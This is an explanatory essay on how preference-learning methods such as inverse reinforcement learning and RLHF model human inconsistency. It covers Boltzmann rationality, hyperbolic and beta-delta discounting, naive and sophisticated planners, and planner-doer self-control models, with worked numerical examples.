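# One Reward or Several Selves: How Models of Human Inconsistency Change What Preference Learning Infers

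## What a system that learns preferences must assume about people

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do. Recommender systems infer tastes from clicks. Companies that train chatbots ask people to compare pairs of answers, and infer from the comparisons what makes an answer good. Each of these inferences requires an assumption about how wants produce behaviour, and the choice of assumption matters more because people are inconsistent.

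Suppose a person on a diet orders a kale smoothie for tomorrow and eats a donut today. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, builds a model of decision-making around this example. An assistant that shops for this person and has a record of both choices could infer that the person prefers donuts and ordered the smoothie by mistake. It could also infer that the diet matters more and the donut was a lapse, or that the person has two sets of wants and sometimes acts on one and sometimes on the other. Each inference would lead the assistant to buy different things, and it cannot tell from the two choices alone which inference is right.

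### Rewards, policies and plans

The usual terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act well by trial and error. A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it, such as 1 for the kale and −1 for the donut. Economists call this a utility function. A policy specifies what the person does in each situation, such as ordering kale in the evening and buying a donut when standing at the counter.

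A Markov decision process describes the setting by listing the possible states, the actions open in each state, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. Here the states might be "evening, with the ordering app open" and "noon, at the counter", and ordering kale in the evening makes it likely that kale is there at noon. Discounting shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today. The value of an action, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that the person can expect afterwards.

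Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a given reward function. To infer the reward, an IRL algorithm must assume some link from reward to behaviour, which it then inverts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this link the behavioural model. IRL works at scale. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

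The simplest behavioural model assumes that people are optimal, meaning that their actions maximise their expected total reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, identify this as the central assumption behind IRL methods. Taken strictly, it easily fails. Someone who picks the donut on eight days and the kale on two, from the same counter, cannot strictly prefer either one and also be optimal every day.

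### From choices to an inferred reward

Most learners therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter α sets how closely choices follow value. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the person approaches perfect maximisation. (Many papers write this parameter as β, a letter that economists use for present bias.) For two options, the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

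log [P(donut) / P(kale)] = α [Q(donut) − Q(kale)]

A learner can now infer the person's preference from the ten snack breaks. Let p be the probability that the person chooses a donut at each break. The likelihood, which is the probability of this exact sequence of eight donuts and two smoothies, is p⁸(1 − p)². If the person valued both snacks equally, p would be 0.5 and the likelihood about 0.001. The likelihood peaks at p = 0.8, where it is nearly seven times as high. Odds of 0.8 to 0.2 are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. With α = 1, the learner infers that the person values a donut about 1.39 units more than a smoothie.

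The inferred gap between the two values depends on α, and is half as large at α = 2 as at α = 1. The learner can infer only the gap, because adding 100 to both values leaves every probability unchanged. For longer tasks, the learner recomputes Q for each candidate reward function, multiplies the choice probabilities over all the observed states and actions, and keeps the candidate that makes the record most likely. A Bayesian learner also weighs each candidate by its prior probability, which gives a distribution over reward functions.

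Rawat and Rust show that two different explanations of the randomness in people's choices lead to the same formula. In econometrics, the person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a momentary shock that the observer cannot see, such as a craving or an upset stomach. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Bayesian IRL treats the same variation as mistakes. So on the two kale days, the person may have really wanted kale or may have chosen it by mistake. An assistant might reasonably try to prevent mistakes, but it should not try to prevent changes of appetite.

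### Why the behavioural model cannot be skipped

A system can predict behaviour without a behavioural model. Imitation learning copies what a person does in each situation without assuming that the person acts well. But a perfect copy of the dieter orders kale and then eats donuts, and it gives no basis for telling what would help the dieter from what would harm them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to infer what they value.

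The preference inferred from the ten snack breaks depends heavily on what the learner assumes about how the person chooses. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the donut comes out 1.39 units ahead. If the learner instead assumes that a donut within reach exerts a pull of 3 units, unrelated to how much the person values it, the same record puts the kale 1.61 units ahead. If it assumes that the person tends to pick the worse option, which reverses the sign of α, the kale comes out 1.39 units ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that even a bias towards simple explanations does not rule out such anti-rational readings. Watching more snack breaks would not show which assumption is right, because all three models predict the same split of eight to two.

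Evans and colleagues compared two models on a simulated diner who went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. Their model, which allowed for temptation by nearby rewards, gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. This result only modestly favors the café, but the probability rises as the model's prior probability of very noisy choices falls.

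Assumptions about what people perceive matter in the same way. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a user who misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates can act exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different payoffs.

The behavioural model also limits how much of the reward function a learner can recover. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers, for example, gives no sign of whether comedies come a close second or a distant one. If the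 viewer's choices instead converge to Boltzmann-rational ones, their frequencies do yield an accurate estimate of the whole function, once the observer fixes the sum of the rewards.

Every model of human behaviour used in preference learning is misspecified to some degree, meaning it differs from how people choose. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, and no learner has such an account.

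### Noise, error and reversal

People are inconsistent in at least three ways, and a learner that treats them alike will go wrong.

Random variation has no consistent direction. The person takes the smoothie on Tuesday and the donut on Wednesday for no reason the observer can see. The Boltzmann formula suits this case, and more data helps because the variation averages out.

Systematic error repeatedly pushes choices in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudgment of very high and very low probabilities, and argue that noisy rationality cannot account for them. False beliefs also cause systematic error. For example, a person who walks to a closed noodle shop may not know that it is closed. If a learner treats such errors as noise, more data only increases its confidence in the wrong reward function.

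*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses part of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons. The paper uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that bias shaped each comparison, then adjusts α for that comparison accordingly. This improved the learned reward even when the model detected bias imperfectly. However, lowering α only gives a suspect judgement less weight and does not correct for the direction of the bias.

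A dieter who plans to eat kale tomorrow but chooses a donut the next day has reversed a plan. Economists call such choices dynamically inconsistent. A person with one stable reward function, a constant discount rate and no new information would not make them. That person would discount tomorrow's kale and tomorrow's donut by the same factor, so if they preferred the kale when planning, they would still prefer it when the time came.

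An experiment in Amsterdam lets us tell these patterns apart. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees a free snack to be delivered in a week, with a choice of apples, bananas, chocolate bars and salty snacks. A week later, they let the employees choose again. Of those who had first picked fruit, 62 to 82% switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on how hungry they were on each occasion. Only 0 to 8% switched the other way.

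Lopsided switching alone does not rule out noise. If people nearly always wanted chocolate and occasionally picked fruit by chance, most of those who ordered fruit would later switch to chocolate. But few people would have ordered fruit to begin with. Among the 50 people who made both choices just after lunch, 74% ordered fruit in advance and only about 30% took it on the day. Random variation around a stable ranking does not turn a majority into a minority.

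The same experiment also shows a systematic error. Among people who would eat the snack after lunch, 44% of those who ordered while hungry chose something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who ordered on a full stomach. Their appetite when ordering did not predict their appetite a week later, yet it affected what they ordered. This error cannot explain the reversals in the after-lunch group, whose appetite was about the same both times.

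Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found reversals in ordinary grocery shopping. They gave 389 customers in Chicago and Los Angeles a budget to order food a week ahead, then let them exchange up to four items on delivery. When customers had no option to commit to the order in advance, 46% exchanged something at least once, and the exchanges left the bundles with less fruit and vegetables and more calories. The researchers tested and rejected the explanation that the exchanges came from one set of tastes plus random shocks from the family that produces the Boltzmann formula.

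The term "reversal" describes behaviour without specifying its cause. The person may be making a systematic error in weighing time, such as hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate rewards extra weight. Or they may have two conflicting sets of wants.

### The choices every learner makes

Designers of a preference learner decide, explicitly or implicitly, how many reward functions a person has, what turns those functions into behaviour, and which of them the system should serve.

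Systems that learn preferences usually assume that each person has one reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that both IRL and RLHF take for granted that a single scalar reward can represent what a person wants, and they doubt that people's values always reduce to one scale. These systems must also assume a behavioural model, which links the reward to what the person does and can be anything from perfect planning to a detailed account of bias.

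Preference reversals raise the question of which reward function a system should serve, even if it assumes that each person has only one. Sadoff and colleagues estimated one set of tastes from customers' advance orders and another from their choices at the door. The exchanges lowered the median inconsistent customer's utility by around 5% when measured by the advance tastes, but raised it by about as much when measured by the tastes at the door. Deciding which set represents the person's good requires a welfare criterion, which the purchases do not provide. Peysakhovich considers it an advantage of models with two systems, one fast and automatic and one slow and deliberate, that they provide a consistent criterion. They do so only if the slow system's reward is the person's true utility, which is an assumption about value.

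| Learner | Reward functions | Link to behaviour | What counts as the person's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Boltzmann IRL | One | Noisy maximisation | The inferred reward |
| Evans and colleagues | One | Noisy planning with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting | The reward with the errors stripped out |
| Peysakhovich | Two | The slow system pays a cost to override the fast one | The slow system's reward |

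Models of human inconsistency fall into two families, depending on how many reward functions they assign to a person. A single-reward model assumes one reward function and attributes inconsistency to noise, bias, false beliefs or limited planning. A multiple-self model assumes two or more sets of preferences in one person and a rule that combines them into choices. Neither kind of model has to make any claim about brain anatomy, and Peysakhovich explicitly disclaims the idea that little people are fighting inside the head.

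Adding a second reward function changes a model's predictions only when the balance between the two shifts with circumstances, such as how soon a donut will arrive. If a person always maximised the same weighted sum of the two, with the same discounting for both, that sum would itself be a single reward function. Economists also speak of a hyperbolic discounter's "selves" at different dates, but those selves share one reward function and differ in the weight they put on each date, so hyperbolic discounting belongs with the single-reward models.

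## One reward function with systematic errors

A designer builds a bias into a behavioural model by changing the calculation that turns rewards into choices, leaving the reward function unchanged. The Boltzmann formula stays the same, but Q(s, a) becomes the value that a person with the bias would compute, which might overweight the next few minutes or rest on a false belief. The bias has its own parameters, such as how steeply the person discounts the future. To infer rewards from choices, a learner searches over reward functions and bias parameters together and favours the combinations that make the observed choices likely.

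Present bias, the extra weight that people put on immediate rewards, shows how this works.

### Discounting that reverses plans

Discounting by a constant factor per unit of time is called exponential discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with general discount functions, points out that only this family keeps the relative weight of two dates fixed whenever the person evaluates them. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 per day chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth $99 to them today, so they take the $100. If both payments are moved thirty days later, both values shrink by the same factor and the person still prefers the $100.

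The economist Strotz showed that discount rates that vary with time produce reversals, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts. Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known example. It multiplies a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as 55 today, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days ahead, the $100 counts as 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 a day later counts as 110/32, or about 3.44. Now the person prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person switches back and takes the $100, although the amounts and the person's liking for money are the same as before.

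Economists more often use beta-delta discounting, which Laibson introduced as a tractable approximation to the hyperbolic curve. The present has weight 1, and a reward d periods away has weight

βδ^d

The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is an extra penalty applied once to any reward that is not immediate. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, $110 tomorrow is worth about $76 now, which is less than the $100 available today. When the same choice is thirty days away, β applies to both payments and cancels out. The extra day then reduces the value of the $110 by only 1%, so it is worth more than the $100.

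Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recall an example from Thaler in which people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. If two apples are worth twice as much as one, the first choice requires βδ to be below a half and the second requires δ to be above a half. An exponential discounter has β = 1, so cannot satisfy both conditions.

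### Naive and sophisticated planners

How a person plans over several steps depends on both their discount function and what they expect to do later. Evans and colleagues model naive planners, who assume that their later self will weigh the options as they do now, and sophisticated planners, who correctly predict that their later self will be tempted.

Both follow the same recursive rule. The probability of choosing action a in state s, considered at delay d, is

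C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

and the expected utility in the exponent is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the person's one reward function, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The two planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner draws it from C(·; s′, d + 1), which evaluates the later choice from today's viewpoint. The sophisticated planner draws it from C(·; s′, 0), which is how the later self will choose, with immediate reward undiscounted. Both planners act with d = 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts its later choices correctly.

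An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 20, with k = 1 per step and no noise. A donut store is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. From the start, the donut counts as 10/4 = 2.5 and the café as 20/6 = 3.3, so a naive planner sets out for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut counts as 10 and the café as 20/3 = 6.7, so the naive planner goes in.

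A sophisticated planner foresees this and values the short route at only 2.5, because it ends in a donut. If a six-step route to the café avoids the store, that route is worth 20/7 ≈ 2.9, so the planner takes it. If the café were worth more than 30, the planner would know it could walk past the store without giving in, and would take the short route.

Evans and colleagues set up the same situation on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch, D1, is near the starting point, and the other, D2, is beside the shortest route to the café. Alice, the naive planner, heads for the café but turns off into D2. Beth, the sophisticated planner, takes a longer route and reaches the café. Alice's walk is hard to explain as good planning, whatever her preferences, because she would have gone to D1 if she preferred donuts and kept walking if she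 preferred the café. Each restaurant also gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be very tempting up close even if its total utility is low.

### Inferring tastes and biases together

A learner sees only the walk. Evans and colleagues describe a possible walker by five things: the utilities U, the prior beliefs p(s) about which restaurants are open, the discount parameter k, the noise parameter α, and a type Y, which says whether the person discounts at all and, if so, naively or with foresight. Calling the whole bundle θ, they apply Bayes' rule:

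P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is uniform over a bounded range for each component. The researchers wrote the planner as a short program and scored each set of parameter values on a grid by how likely it was to produce the observed path. A designer can add a different bias by editing the program, without changing the inference procedure.

Under the model, Alice's walk implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, but not by too much. With the invented numbers, she sets out for the café only if its value divided by 6 exceeds 10/4, so the café must be worth more than 15. She gives in at the door only if its value divided by 3 is less than 10, so the café must be worth less than 30.

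Those limits depend on k. At k = 0.5 the café's value lies between 14 and 20, and at k = 2 it lies between about 16 and 50. At k = 0 no value can explain the walk without noise or some other error. A learner that does not know k cannot distinguish a mild preference for the café with mild present bias from a strong preference with strong present bias. The posterior for Beth's walk shows the same trade-off, with the best fit where the café's utility and the discount rate are in balance. If the café were valuable enough relative to k, she could have gone straight past the donuts.

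This joint inference gave a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café, even though the diner ate donuts on two visits out of three. On the café visit, the diner took Beth's detour, which someone who simply liked donuts best would have had no reason to take. The two donut visits are compatible with a preference for the café, because even a sophisticated planner gives in when no route avoids the temptation. The model without time inconsistency treats the detour as noise and can make only vague predictions of the diner's next choices.

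### Other explanations of the same walk

Present bias is only one explanation for Alice's path. She may have wanted a donut all along without knowing that D1 was open, so that D2 was the nearest store she knew of. Evans and colleagues model this by giving the walker a probability distribution over which restaurants are open and having her update it when she sees them. Similarly, if the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have walked there for noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. If the learner thinks she firmly believed the shop was open, her path is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. But the learner can't infer anything about her taste for noodles if she did not believe the shop was open.

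Short planning can produce Alice's walk too. Suppose she does not discount, and plans five steps ahead at the start but only one step ahead at the door of the donut store, where she is hungry and in a hurry. At the start she considers both places and heads for the café, but at the door the café is too many steps away for her to consider, so she takes the donut. On this account the café could be worth any amount above 10.

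| Explanation of Alice's walk | Value of the café, if a donut is worth 10 | Help that would suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting, k = 1 | 15 to 30 | A route that avoids D2 |
| Naive discounting, k = 2 | About 16 to 50 | A route that avoids D2 |
| No discounting, thinks D1 is closed | Below 10 | Telling her that D1 is open |
| No discounting, looks one step ahead at the door | Above 10, with no upper limit | A reminder of the café |
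| Very noisy choices | Almost anything | Unclear |

When a learner's model cannot represent the real reason for a choice, the learner will attribute the choice to the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences when the model omits part of the traveller's situation. If the model omitted Alice's ignorance of D1, the learner would infer that she especially likes D2.

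Evans and colleagues tested whether people's explanations of these walks match their model's inferences. In the first experiment, after learning that the walker knew the area and seeing two earlier episodes that suggested the walker liked the café, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

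The second experiment removed the background information. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's, and the researchers sorted them into categories. This time, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency, both among the participants and in the model. Bayesian inference penalises an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values, and present bias works only if the café's value falls within a band like the one from 15 to 30. The model therefore inferred temptation mainly when other evidence had made the alternatives less likely.

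In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three restaurant visits, and 54% judged that the diner preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, it is also compatible with an even split. The result shows that many people do not equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. All three experiments compare the model with people's guesses about a fictional person. They do not test whether the inferred preferences would be right for a real person, and Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgement.

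### One self per date

Sophisticated present bias is a borderline case for a single-reward model, because economists usually solve it as a game among several selves. Abbring and colleagues write it with two value functions. In simplified form, the value that governs the choice of action a at date t is

w(a) = u(a) + βδ E[v at t + 1]

while the value that earlier selves place on what happens from date t onwards is

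v = u(a) + δ E[v at t + 1]

where a is now the action that the self at date t really takes. Yesterday's self would like today's self to maximise v. Today's self maximises w, which gives the future less weight. Each self therefore chooses its best response to what it expects the later selves to do.

When the problem has a last date, it can be solved by working backwards. The last self has no future to consider, so its choice follows from u alone. Each earlier self takes the later choices as given, which yields a unique plan apart from ties. Problems without a last date are harder. Abbring and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in their setting, but *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* cites work by Krusell and Smith on a model of saving in which the game has a continuum of equilibria. One reward function with one value of β can then predict many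 different patterns of behaviour, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing among them before it can compute a likelihood.

Even so, this is a single-reward model, because the same u appears in both equations. Setting β to 1 makes the two value functions coincide and ends the conflict. A learner that inverts the model recovers one reward function and two discount factors, though the two factors are hard to estimate separately using ordinary choices.

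Describing a person as several selves is also partly optional. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a study of loan contracts, gives borrowers time-consistent preferences but lets their discounting vary at random. The standard naive borrower is a limiting case in which the borrower is certain of being patient in future. Assessing welfare still requires choosing whose view counts, and the study's finding that people borrow too much and repay too late relies on the preferences of a long-run self without present bias.

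### Foresight that changes with the situation

Evans and colleagues' planners consider the whole route, even when they discount later rewards badly. People look less far ahead than this, and how far they look varies with circumstances. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this while keeping one reward function.

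The SC-AIRL method trains several policies on a shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly for a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. During training, a classifier is trained to distinguish the participants' moves from the policies' moves, and the method extracts the reward from the classifier. A second stage fits a "router" that assigns a probability to each planning depth based on the current state. The predicted action is a mixture of what the different policies would do.

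The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes held out from training, SC-AIRL's top prediction matched the participant's action 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway. Standard adversarial IRL, which plans over the full horizon, reached 55% and 63%. A version that mixed planning depths but kept the mixture fixed within each episode reached 62% and 68%. Letting the mixture change within an episode therefore accounts for about 3 of the 10 points gained over standard adversarial IRL on the road and 4 of the 9 on the highway. Plain imitation, which uses no reward function, scored higher than all three, at 69% and 79%.

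In these tasks, a better model of planning improved the predictions of behaviour but changed the inferred rewards much less. The correlation between SC-AIRL's reward and the standard method's reward averaged about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The learned reward did sometimes differ from what participants usually did. On the road, it favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten types of situation compared, although participants more often stood still in six of them.

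Kim and colleagues also compared inferred foresight with questionnaires. Participants whose planning depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and lost statistical significance after the researchers controlled for task score. A link with impulsivity was clearer on the highway than on the road. However, the highway measure of how depth changes near another car varied considerably between training runs, so it is too early to treat it as a stable personal trait.

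### Faulty memories and false beliefs

A learner can infer a person's false beliefs more easily if it models how they arise. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) traces them to memory. Its simulated user chooses Boltzmann-rationally given their beliefs, but their record of past observations decays. Someone looking for a misplaced phone, for example, may search several odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. A memory can also change after it is stored, so the user has to recompute their beliefs from the whole corrupted record at every step.

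The learner keeps a set of guesses about how fast the user forgets, and for each guess a set of possible corrupted memories. After each action, it raises the weight of the guesses under which that action was likely. In a simulated maze, where the user must see an object, remember it and walk to the matching exit, the learner recovered the true memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this estimate to decide whether a hint is enough or the user needs direct advice. However, the learner already knew the maze and the general form of forgetting. It also computed each candidate user's policy in advance, which requires knowing the user's goal, so the experiment shows how to infer beliefs when preferences are known.

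Inferring rewards and beliefs together is harder than inferring either alone. For a general decision problem with three states and two actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 unknowns across the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but the person's policy supplies only three numbers. The observer therefore has to fix some of the unknowns in advance. In research on professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers could treat the reward as known, because a server wants to win the game, and infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Most methods instead assume that beliefs are accurate and infer the reward, including methods that learn directly from recorded transitions without an explicit model of beliefs.

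Some work infers both people's rewards and why their knowledge is imperfect. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 study by Hoiles and colleagues of commenting on YouTube, which assumes that attention takes effort and estimates how much, together with people's rewards. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether someone chose badly because they could not work out the best option or because they believed something false.

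### People who are still learning

In all the models above, the person's tastes and biases stay fixed while the learner observes their choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a film viewer who is still finding out what they like, so the viewer's early choices are weaker evidence of their tastes than later ones.

When the viewer's choices converge to Boltzmann-rational ones, the observer can estimate the rewards by counting how often the viewer has chosen each option, taking logarithms, subtracting their average and dividing by the rationality parameter α. For a person who chose donuts eight times and kale twice, with α = 1, this gives 0.69 for the donut and −0.69 for the kale, the same gap of 1.39 as before. The estimates contain errors because the observer has seen only a sample of choices and because the viewer's own estimates were wrong early on. If the viewer learns fast enough, both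 kinds of error shrink towards zero on average. This guarantee is weak for options the viewer rarely picks, because a small change in a tiny frequency changes its logarithm a lot.

If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can predict the best option well by an even simpler method, naming whatever the viewer chose last.

These results cover mistakes that fade with experience. A present-biased viewer who keeps choosing thrillers over the documentaries they mean to watch may never converge to the choices the method assumes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work the case of learners whose rationality has lasting limits.

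## Planner and doer: two-self models in economics

The economist Richard Thaler once put out a bowl of cashews for some fellow graduate students while dinner was cooking. They quickly ate half of it, so he hid the bowl in the pantry, and everyone thanked him. In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler recalls that the guests then wondered why they were glad to lose the cashews. A basic axiom of economics is that an extra option cannot make people worse off, because they can always turn it down.

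Sophisticated present bias offers one explanation, since guests who expect to give in are better off without the nuts. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) offers another. It models a person as an organisation with one far-sighted planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer cares only about pleasure in its own period. The planner wants to maximise the doers' total pleasure over a lifetime, but only the doers eat and spend. Economists already had a theory for such conflicts in the principal-agent model, in which a firm's owner tries to get managers with other interests to act as the owner would like.

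In Strotz's theory, today's self conflicts with tomorrow's. *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Thaler's Nobel prize, points out that the planner and the doer instead exist at the same time. The parameters β and k in the discounting formulas are fixed traits, whereas in the planner-doer model a person's self-control depends on how hard it is to exert willpower and what rules the planner can impose.

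### Guilt and rules

The planner has two ways to restrain a doer. The first is to change the doer's incentives, which Thaler compares to making the doer feel guilty. Guilt acts like a tax on consumption because it makes every bite less enjoyable. A doer who feels guilty enough stops before the bowl is empty, but has enjoyed the nuts less.

The second is to impose a rule that limits what the doer can choose. Thaler could have brought out only the right number of nuts and let everyone finish them without guilt. But rules are not always available and can be too rigid, so people use a mixture of the two.

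People also need a reason to keep the rules they impose on themselves, such as never borrowing to pay for a holiday. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, suggest that people remember their past motives poorly and so judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse then becomes a precedent that makes later restraint harder, which gives people a reason to keep the rule today.

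Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, puts the first tool into mathematical form. Suppose a doer has an amount of money m within reach. Without restraint it spends all of it, because each extra unit brings some pleasure. Willpower bends the doer's utility curve down until it peaks at a lower amount, c. The doer then stops at c because it wants nothing more. In simplified form, its utility is

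ln(c) − φ(m − c)²

The logarithm is the pleasure of spending c, and the second term is the self-control cost, whose size φ sets. It is zero if the doer spends everything available, and it rises faster and faster the more the doer holds back.

### Why a compulsory pension raises saving

A consistent saver with logarithmic utility earns 10 this year and nothing next year. With no interest and no discounting, the saver spends 5 each year. If a compulsory pension takes 2 of this year's income and pays it back next year, the saver cuts voluntary saving from 5 to 3, and total saving stays at 5.

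If the person has a self-control cost, with φ = 0.05, the planner's best plan without the pension is to spend about 7.44 this year and save 2.56. The pension leaves the doer only 8 to spend, so there is less temptation to resist. The person then spends about 6.59 and saves 3.41 in total, of which 1.41 is voluntary. Voluntary saving falls by about 1.15, less than the 2 saved through the pension.

The Academy supports this prediction with a 2014 study of Danish data by Chetty and colleagues, who found that automatic pension saving neither crowded out other saving nor increased debt. However, inertia would produce the same result, because people who never revisit their savings plans would not offset a pension, whether or not they find saving a strain.

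Borrowing provides a second test. A consistent saver who would give up a lot of next year's money for a little now should borrow until the trade-off matches the interest rate. Someone with a rule against borrowing stops before that point, so they look far more impatient, with a personal discount rate well above the interest rate. The Academy mentions several studies that found such discount rates.

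Shefrin also divides money into mental accounts for current income, savings and future income. A credit card lets people spend future income early. Taking money from a more protected account carries an "entry fee" in lost utility, so people either leave the account alone or take a substantial amount. For example, they might pay off a credit card in full or run up a large balance, but not borrow a single dollar. Separate accounts can also explain why people keep savings while paying higher interest on card debt. If they used the savings to clear the card, they might soon run up the debt again.

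### Turning two selves into one objective

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) modeled the conflict as a solvable game between a patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves, each of which acts once. All the selves get the same utility from what happens in a given period, and they differ only in that the short-run selves ignore the future.

In each period, the long-run self first chooses a level of self-control, r, which changes the short-run self's utility from u(y, 0, a) to u(y, r, a). Here y is the person's situation, such as their wealth, and a is an action. The short-run self then sees r and takes the action it now likes best. The long-run self cannot set r in advance for later periods.

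To get the short-run self to choose a particular action a, the long-run self looks for the cheapest r that makes a the best choice. The self-control cost, C(y, a), is the utility lost by using that r instead of none. Because a short-run self ignores the future, the long-run self can predict its response to any r exactly. In effect, the long-run self picks the action and pays the cost. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of the game match the solutions of a single maximisation problem, which is to choose actions that maximise the expected value of

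Σ δ^(t−1) [u(yₜ, 0, aₜ) − C(yₜ, aₜ)]

The proof assumes that using self-control always lowers utility, that enough of it can induce any action, that utility is continuous, and that the long-run self can break a tie with a negligible loss of utility. Under those conditions, the model can be rewritten without the short-run selves, as a single objective that an economist can solve with the usual tools for one decision-maker.

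That objective is still not an ordinary reward function over outcomes, because the cost depends on what else the person could have had. In the simplest version,

C(y, a) = γ [max u(y, 0, a′) − u(y, 0, a)]

where the maximum runs over all available actions a′. Eating kale costs more willpower beside a tray of donuts than in an empty kitchen, although the kale is the same.

This version reproduces the reversal between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Suppose the person spends the money on arrival, utility equals the amount, and δ = 0.99 per day. Waiting is then worth 108.9 minus a self-control cost of 100γ, so the person takes the $100 if γ is above 0.089. If the person must make a binding choice thirty days ahead, neither payment tempts today's short-run self, so the self-control cost is zero and the person chooses the $110. Beta-delta discounting with β = 1/(1 + γ) produces the same two choices.

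The cost also lowers saving. For a person with logarithmic utility who can spend all their wealth at any time, the best plan is to carry over a constant share of it each period:

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.9, the share is 90% when self-control takes no effort and about 82% when γ = 1. In another version of the model, a bank can restore the 90% without any need for willpower. People decide how much cash to withdraw while they are at the bank, where there is nothing to buy. They take out exactly what they want to spend and later spend all of it at a nightclub. If they unexpectedly receive a small sum at the nightclub, they spend that too, but they would save most of the same sum if it reached their bank account.

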